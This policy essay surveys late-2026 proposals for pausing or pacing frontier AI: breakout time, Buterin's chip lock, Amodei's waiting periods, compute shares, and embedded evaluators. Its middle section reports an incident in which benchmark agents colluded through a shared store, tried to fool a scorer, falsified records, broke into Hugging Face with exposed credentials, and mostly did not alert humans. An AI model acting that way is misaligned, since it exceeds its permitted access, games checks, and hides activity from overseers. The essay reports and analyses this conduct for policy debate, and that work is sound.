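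The seriousness of a violation depends on how long the violator then needs to build something dangerous. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at peak speed could break MIRI's ceiling in 28 hours, before any inspector noticed. But it would need about 19 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance of finding it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having the material for a bomb, a margin known as breakout time. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team, starting with the models and chips the rules permit, would need to build AI with a dangerous capability, such as improving itself without human help or designing a pandemic virus. It has to be longer than the time other countries need to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out.

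One version of this proposal, from September 2026, aims for a breakout time of two to three years. This leaves room for bad forecasts. Governments can still react if an estimated three years turns out to be one, but probably not if an estimated one year turns out to be four months. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each owner have fewer chips. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, regulators would tighten one or both limits.

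Breakout time is a better target than a fixed number of operations because it measures the margin that enforcement needs. But it is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium, because better AI models speed up the work on their successors, while enriching the second half of the uranium for a bomb takes about as much work as the first. Efficiency gains also shorten the margin. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in two years the hidden cluster could train a model as good as Grok 4 in about two months.

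If self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the present pace, companies would have to delete their strongest models or give up many of their chips to achieve a breakout time of three years. Deleting those models would not recall others that anyone can already download. So a government that wants three years of breakout time when it needs it may have to restrict something now, which goes beyond preparation.

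### Buterin's worldwide cut in compute

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a much blunter tool in *d/acc*, the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He argues that a year of preparing as if for war can achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He would rather rely on making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, and would want the ability to cut compute if that were not enough.

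Vitalik Buterin describes a design in which every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets the chip keep running only if it receives three new signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running. Consumer devices would be exempt. Buterin thinks the system would do developers little harm until a crisis came.

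Because every chip would need the same signatures, the cut would be fair between rivals. But losing at least nine-tenths of all compute would shut down many services that run on existing models, which most proposals for a pause leave in use. The chips need all three signatures, so any one body could also stop them by refusing to sign, and criminals could stop them by disabling one body's systems. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of a disaster, yet they would have the strongest reasons to demand chips without the lock.

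Coinlive quotes a critic who called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. That's a fair answer about the politics, but chips already in use are a separate problem because they lack the component. The lock could cut compute by 90 percent only after new chips had largely replaced them.

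### Whether readiness invites a premature pause

A government that can stop AI training by signing an order is more likely to do so than one that would first have to pass a law and hire inspectors. It might act on a false alarm, or use the power against a company it dislikes. If readiness raises the chance of a needless two-year pause from 2 percent to 10 percent, it adds about two months of expected delay, which has to be counted within the half-point that Ana set aside for downsides.

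But governments without good tools also intervene, as the ban on Claude Fable showed. After a frightening incident, an unprepared government would have to choose between doing nothing and something drastic, such as closing data centres. One with inspectors and chip records could stop a single training run, or learn that the alarm was false. Sawyer signed for this reason, which seems right for governments that would feel compelled to act anyway, but less convincing for one that would otherwise have stayed out. A law could reduce the danger by making every pause expire after a few months unless the legislature renews it.

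### Whether preparing is a way to avoid deciding

People who think the danger is already here worry instead that a promise to prepare for a pause may appeal to companies because it lets them continue training. The July statement attracted 1,324 people with conflicting views partly because it obliged none of them to do anything. By September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted more, and in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) they called on all frontier laboratories to immediately establish an agreed framework for pacing.

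Buterin's position has moved in that direction. In December 2025 he responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres by saying that policymakers should build a pause button rather than slow AI then, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. In July 2026 he suggested agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a temporary halt, such as a pandemic, a surge in unemployment from automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI (Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*). In November he went further and called a slower build-up of computing power "quite net good", according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026). He reasoned that better algorithms would make up for the missing data centres within a few years, and that the world needs the time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

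Preparing and slowing down are compatible, so the objection applies only to people who offer one as a substitute for the other. We can identify such people by whether they accept tasks that others can check. PauseAI's list for governments includes identifying which companies and data centres have AI chips, setting up a licensing body, and making chip designers install software that can enforce a licence. A government could add a rehearsal, in which a company stops a real training run for a day and inspectors try to confirm that it has stopped. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the statement, wants the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

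Some of this work also gets harder each year it is delayed. If a registry records all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Until the registry exists, factories keep adding chips that somebody may later have to find. Someone undecided about a pause can therefore put off the threshold and the order to stop, but has good reason to want the registry now.

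## Slowing development without stopping it

With inspectors and chip records in place, a government could also slow training without ordering a stop. Under pacing, companies would keep building stronger models, but rules would limit how quickly one followed another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for this in two essays from September and November 2026. The AI Futures Project had already outlined possible rules in August, and OpenAI published its own proposal in November.

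### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet do much deceiving, cheating or hacking and researchers had no good use for the extra time. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment and testing, and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

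Two developments persuaded him that the industry needed this time urgently. One is that AI now speeds up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 percent of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in November. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which means that what used to be a year's progress would take between about nine months and four months.

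### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The other development was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the break-in and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are from METR and one is from the safety group Redwood Research.

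On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through a large set of hacking tests called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. In an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified flaw doesn't lead to the code, so the task is impossible. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

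OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they fetched software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages there and later asked for help. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work and invented a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. Some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

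The agents worked out how to calculate the hidden codes within hours, and could have got full marks by submitting them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. They spent the following days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI was not using.

The agents were looking for records stored at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for the site that had been exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own programs there. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their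 runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One overrode its doubts, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative. A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified records, apparently as small tests of ways to trick the scorer.

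OpenAI had an earlier warning. Agents gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, repaired the weakness, set up a new store and approved a restart on 7 July. A day later, the agents had a new message board running. The three days between the outage and the approval were hardly enough to find out why agents keep looking for ways around their restrictions.

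Better isolation and solvable tasks might well have prevented this attack without any slowdown, but Amodei is worried about more capable agents. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He could easily be wrong about the timing.

The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it, and they warn that they may have missed errors or deception. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

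### Three steps and five principles

Under Amodei's September plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for laws. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping advanced chips from China and protecting American models from theft. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

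In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
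2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
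5. Regulators can block models above certain capability thresholds if the company's safety measures have not improved to match.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how quickly one model follows another. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most about 40 percent, and by less if the company carries on with its older model during the wait. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait could make it three and a half times as long. The rule would slow runaway development much more than ordinary progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days. A regulator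 would also have to define "much more capable" carefully, or companies could avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

The fifth principle has no numbers yet. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits, and figures from his own company support his view. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is under a fifth of what Grok 4 took, so a limit based on Grok 4's training compute would not cover them.

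Mowshowitz doubts that the first two principles would change much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the major laboratories already test their models, and that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little. The regulator's power to block a model partly addresses these objections, if officials are willing to use it.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

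About a week after the employees' July statement, the AI Futures Project published four tentative options for American law. It would generally start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding ones, but use only one of the middle two.

The simplest option is a temporary stop on training, during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The project thinks the government could order this today with almost no preparation. It would keep the stop in place only until there are rules under which training can resume, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

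A rule could slow training without stopping it by requiring companies to use minimum shares of their compute for other work. For example, it might require at least 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. Anthropic's safety work received about 6 percent of its research compute in the week it sampled. Its share of the company's total compute was smaller, since research is only part of that total, so a 25 percent minimum would more than quadruple it.

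The project would make companies publish the code and results from this share, so that no one had to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used the share for capability research would then pay for all of it while its competitors benefited. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore start at about 5 percent and raise the share as auditors learned which exceptions to allow.

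Another drawback of a fixed share is that it gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. According to the project, time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research.

Under a nine-month lag, companies would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it in their research, three times the longest wait Amodei suggests. In the project's simulations, the lag allows faster progress than the compute shares at first and slower progress later. It also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research could accept the lag because they would expect it to have little effect.

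The project estimates America's lead in capability at four to eight months, so if China doesn't adopt the lag, American researchers might have to work with weaker AI than their Chinese counterparts. But China's progress would probably slow as well, since its companies learn a lot from American models.

The project prefers to cap risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. The company would have to keep this average below a limit of, for example, 1 percent a month. It could choose how, perhaps by using safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

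This option is open to abuse because it depends on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse because the same percentages apply to everyone.

The project is confident that strong pacing should begin at about the time AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for full automation range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strong pacing now, but all support an immediate trial of a moderate version.

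### How 1 percent a month becomes 40 percent

The ceiling comes from the project's worked example, in which the takeoff period lasts eighteen months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The assessors in the example think the rule could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies operating for eighteen months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 0.58, so the total risk is about 42 percent. At full speed, the same method gives a risk of about 2.5 percent per company per month.

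All these figures are illustrative judgements, and the total is sensitive to how many companies there are and how long the takeoff period lasts:

| Companies | Takeoff period | Average risk per company per month | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 1% | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 1% | 60% |
| 5 | 18 months | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 30 months | 0.57% | 40% |
| 3 | 18 months | 0.2% | 10% |

The second row is a problem for the proposal, because pacing should make the takeoff period longer. The project thinks the United States could gain about a year by slowing down alone. If that stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and the companies stayed at 1 percent, the total risk would be 60 percent. A regulator who wanted to keep the total at 40 percent would have to lower the average as the takeoff grew longer. New companies at the frontier would also raise the total, since each would bring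 its own allowance of risk.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limiting how capable models may become. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

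OpenAI proposes perplexity as its main yardstick, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it was not trained on. Researchers calculate the log-perplexity by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then removing the minus sign. A lower score means better predictions.

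GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token probabilities of 37 and 40 percent. Below 0.8, or about 45 percent, OpenAI's models showed striking new abilities in hacking and mathematics, so a small change in the score can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

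Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity describes only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can then make a model much more capable without changing the score. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
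| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He would prefer to test finished models, measure how well they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research, along with embedded auditors and a waiting period before internal use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

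Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations. A rule could require safeguards when either perplexity or a capability score crossed a limit, which would cover both GPT-4.5 and o3. More seriously, the proposal doesn't specify what developers must achieve before passing the first limit. OpenAI wants the test to be about how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that the company has not said what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

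### What has to be true about the risk

People can support pacing without thinking catastrophe is likely, but they have to think the risk is serious. They also have to expect companies to use the extra time well, because a slower takeoff means more months in which something can go wrong. If the period grows from 18 months to 30 while the total risk falls from 75 percent to 40, the average hazard has to fall from nearly 8 percent a month to about 1.7. Each month would have to be roughly four and a half times safer, which extra time alone would not achieve.

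Supporters of pacing must also believe that careful developers can build AI safely in the time available. Ben has good reason to support it, because he thinks alignment is manageable but fears that companies will rush. Ana has less to gain, because she fears that no project using present methods will succeed, and another year or two of careful work would probably not change that.

Amodei is closer to Ben. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. An answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause comes from fear of rivals and how much from confidence in safety methods.

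### Whether 40 percent is tolerable

The AI Futures Project itself calls its ceiling of 1 percent risk a month "enormously high" in one sense. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project's ceiling is equivalent to about one in 73,000 per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a catastrophe far worse than a plane crash.

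Several politicians think slowing down is not enough. Congressman Ro Khanna said Amodei's September plan "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that after the November essay, Congressman Greg Casar promoted a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

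The project defends a 40 percent risk as what the United States might achieve alone without losing its lead, compared with 75 percent for the alternative in its example. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, allowing regulators to aim for a much lower risk. This is a good argument for slowing development rather than doing nothing, but a poor one for choosing that over a halt that other countries would join. Someone who believes the project's numbers should regard slowing down in one country as a stopgap.

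Pacing is easier to defend for people who start with a lower estimate of the risk. If pacing cut Amodei's 25 percent chance of things going very badly by the same proportion as in the project's example, about 13 percent would remain. His figure covers more than extinction, but few people would accept a 13 percent risk if a safer policy were available.

### Who gains from a slower pace

The opposite complaint is that a slowdown protects the leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulation for laboratories with many lawyers lets established companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying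 to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

Amodei's own words lend some support to this complaint. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to a company that already has an advantage. A rule that reserved most compute for paying customers might even be profitable for the leading companies, because they could spend less on training while earning more from existing models.

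Some of the proposed rules would favour the leading companies more than other rules would. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, although under Amodei's proposal a small company would face them only as it approached the frontier. The waiting period would first restrict the company with the strongest new model, giving its rivals time to catch up. Amodei proposed the waiting period while Anthropic was at or near the front, which is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. However, the 14-day wait Anthropic has imposed on itself would cost it much less than the 60 to 90 days he wants for every company.

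## Close monitoring, and the case against new rules

Pacing would hold companies back before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. Under close monitoring, companies could train any model as fast as they liked, but outsiders would learn what they were building and how it behaved. People who want monitoring and little else usually think the risk is moderate, or too uncertain to justify restrictions without better evidence.

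Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took roughly this view in July 2026, when he proposed a new body to test frontier models. "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here," he wrote, recommending "cautious optimism", according to The Indian Express's *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

Uncertainty can be a good reason to wait. Suppose someone thinks the probability of catastrophe is either 1 percent or 25 percent, with a two-in-three chance that it is the lower figure. The average is 9 percent, which sounds high enough for drastic action, but there is a two-in-three chance that such action would gain very little. If a year of monitoring would show which figure is right, it may be better to wait a year. The argument for waiting fails if much of the danger falls within that year, or if nobody could act on a bad result.

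Some people who want an eventual pause worry that pausing too early would use up political support. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, an essay that rejects this worry, calls it a belief in "pausing credit". On this view, the public will tolerate only a few months of pause, and may turn against safety measures altogether if those months pass without any sign of disaster.

### What existing rules can compel

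None of the main laws, agreements and proposals clearly gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Strongest consequence for a company | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Law | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the European market | None stated, though regulators can order a company to reduce a serious risk |
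| White House Accord | Voluntary | Bad publicity | None outside the company |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | A critical public report | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Pilot agreements with the company | A critical public report, with more limits on its contents | None |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | None, though it might coordinate a slowdown |

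California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish safety information about each new model above that threshold and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger.

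Going by Jared Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models may already fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, although the law also counts later fine-tuning, which may put some of them over it.

In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge might order changes at the company, but a contested lawsuit often lasts years, so a training run that takes months could finish before any ruling.

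The European rules go further. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the European market. A company with many European customers has a strong reason to comply. But the Commission's clearest authority is over sales, so it has much less power over a research model that an American company uses only internally.

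President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Signatories promise technical controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everything. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the controls should cover training as well as use. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

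Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the ceremony without signing.

The deadlines came later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. That committee could probably get a training run stopped, but a company's board could already do that before the accord.

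### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The leading AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test frontier models for hacking ability, biological dangers and deception. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them to be offered in the United States.

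The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying this approach "could be ratcheted up", including by coordinating a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Companies would presumably have to agree to a slowdown. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with legal power to block unsafe models. In November he extended the idea to blocking training runs.

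A body that can keep models off the American market would have considerable influence over any company that sells there, including foreign companies. It would have less influence over Chinese developers that sell mainly at home or release their models for anyone to download. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that China has asked for a global organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States.

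The timing of the tests is a bigger weakness. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have reached a pre-release review. Apollo also warns that a misaligned model might sabotage its successor long before the public sees either. Much of the danger also depends on how well a company monitors its own models, which nobody can judge by testing the model alone.

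### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Companies had begun giving outsiders more access before the summer's incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and to the text those models write while they reason.

Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR goes much further. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

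Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

METR negotiated its terms, and they could have been much worse. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to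 approve the full text of reports. Three days later, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position. No law sets minimum terms, so the next evaluator will have to negotiate its own.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four groups doing quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
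- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- METR is making two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

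Sam Altman had promised "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

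Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the four groups are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

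Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. It objects that OpenAI often approves the members of each team, and that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. These complaints seem fair. An evaluator who can hear about a problem only from approved staff, and can report it only if the company confirms it, will struggle to expose what managers want to hide.

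### Whether watching is enough

Even METR's better terms at Anthropic have drawn criticism. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Such social ties would probably require an accountant to decline an audit.

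METR does lack a bank supervisor's authority. The supervisor works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't send the supervisor home, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Its November estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up drew a lot of attention, and it came from the people Gyges considers compromised. So METR's ties have not kept it from publishing uncomfortable findings, but no one was required to act on this one.

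Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditing, a problem that better contracts can't fix. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed rules, but AI companies rarely make precise safety claims that anyone could prove false. It is also hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is safe or because its training taught it to pass. Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers can debate what it means and develop standards from it.

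Her proposal conflicts with the companies' wish for secrecy, although much of the evidence about misbehaviour could probably be public without helping a competitor build a better model. The proposal would reduce dependence on a few evaluators the companies choose.

People who think the risk is high mainly object that information alone doesn't stop anything. In July OpenAI approved a restart of its hacking tests three days after its agents had caused an outage. An embedded evaluator might have objected to the restart but could not have prevented it. Monitoring makes most sense alongside readiness to pause, which allows quick action on what the monitors find. Without that readiness, the person who waited a year to learn whether the risk was 1 percent or 25 percent might learn that it was 25 percent, and training might continue anyway.

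### Opponents who think the danger is small

Other people oppose a pause altogether, and some of them oppose any new rules. Some opponents of a pause think there is little danger, while others think a pause would fail or do harm even if the danger were great.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AI is unlikely to kill all humans soon. He also thinks a successful AI civilisation would be highly valuable even without humans in it, so he would count human extinction as a smaller loss than most people would. Most people would reject that view, but his case doesn't need it if he is right that the risk is low.

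Hanson also distrusts the people who would run a pause. He says that attempts to slow big changes have typically just blocked them indefinitely. He expects AI to be much harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, because making those weapons took scarce materials and skills, while the number of countries and firms that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast. A pause would be meant to give people time to get dramatically better at controlling AI, and he sees little reason to think they are close to doing so.

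One of his readers replied that companies could gain from extra time without discovering anything new. The reader expected nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to come from careless mistakes, which companies could avoid by applying existing safety methods more carefully. Hanson objected that this sounded like a reason to regulate anything. The reader was willing to apply it to every product "whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering us". Few products fit that description. The July attack, which better isolation might well have prevented, fits the reader's view that carelessness is a large source of risk.

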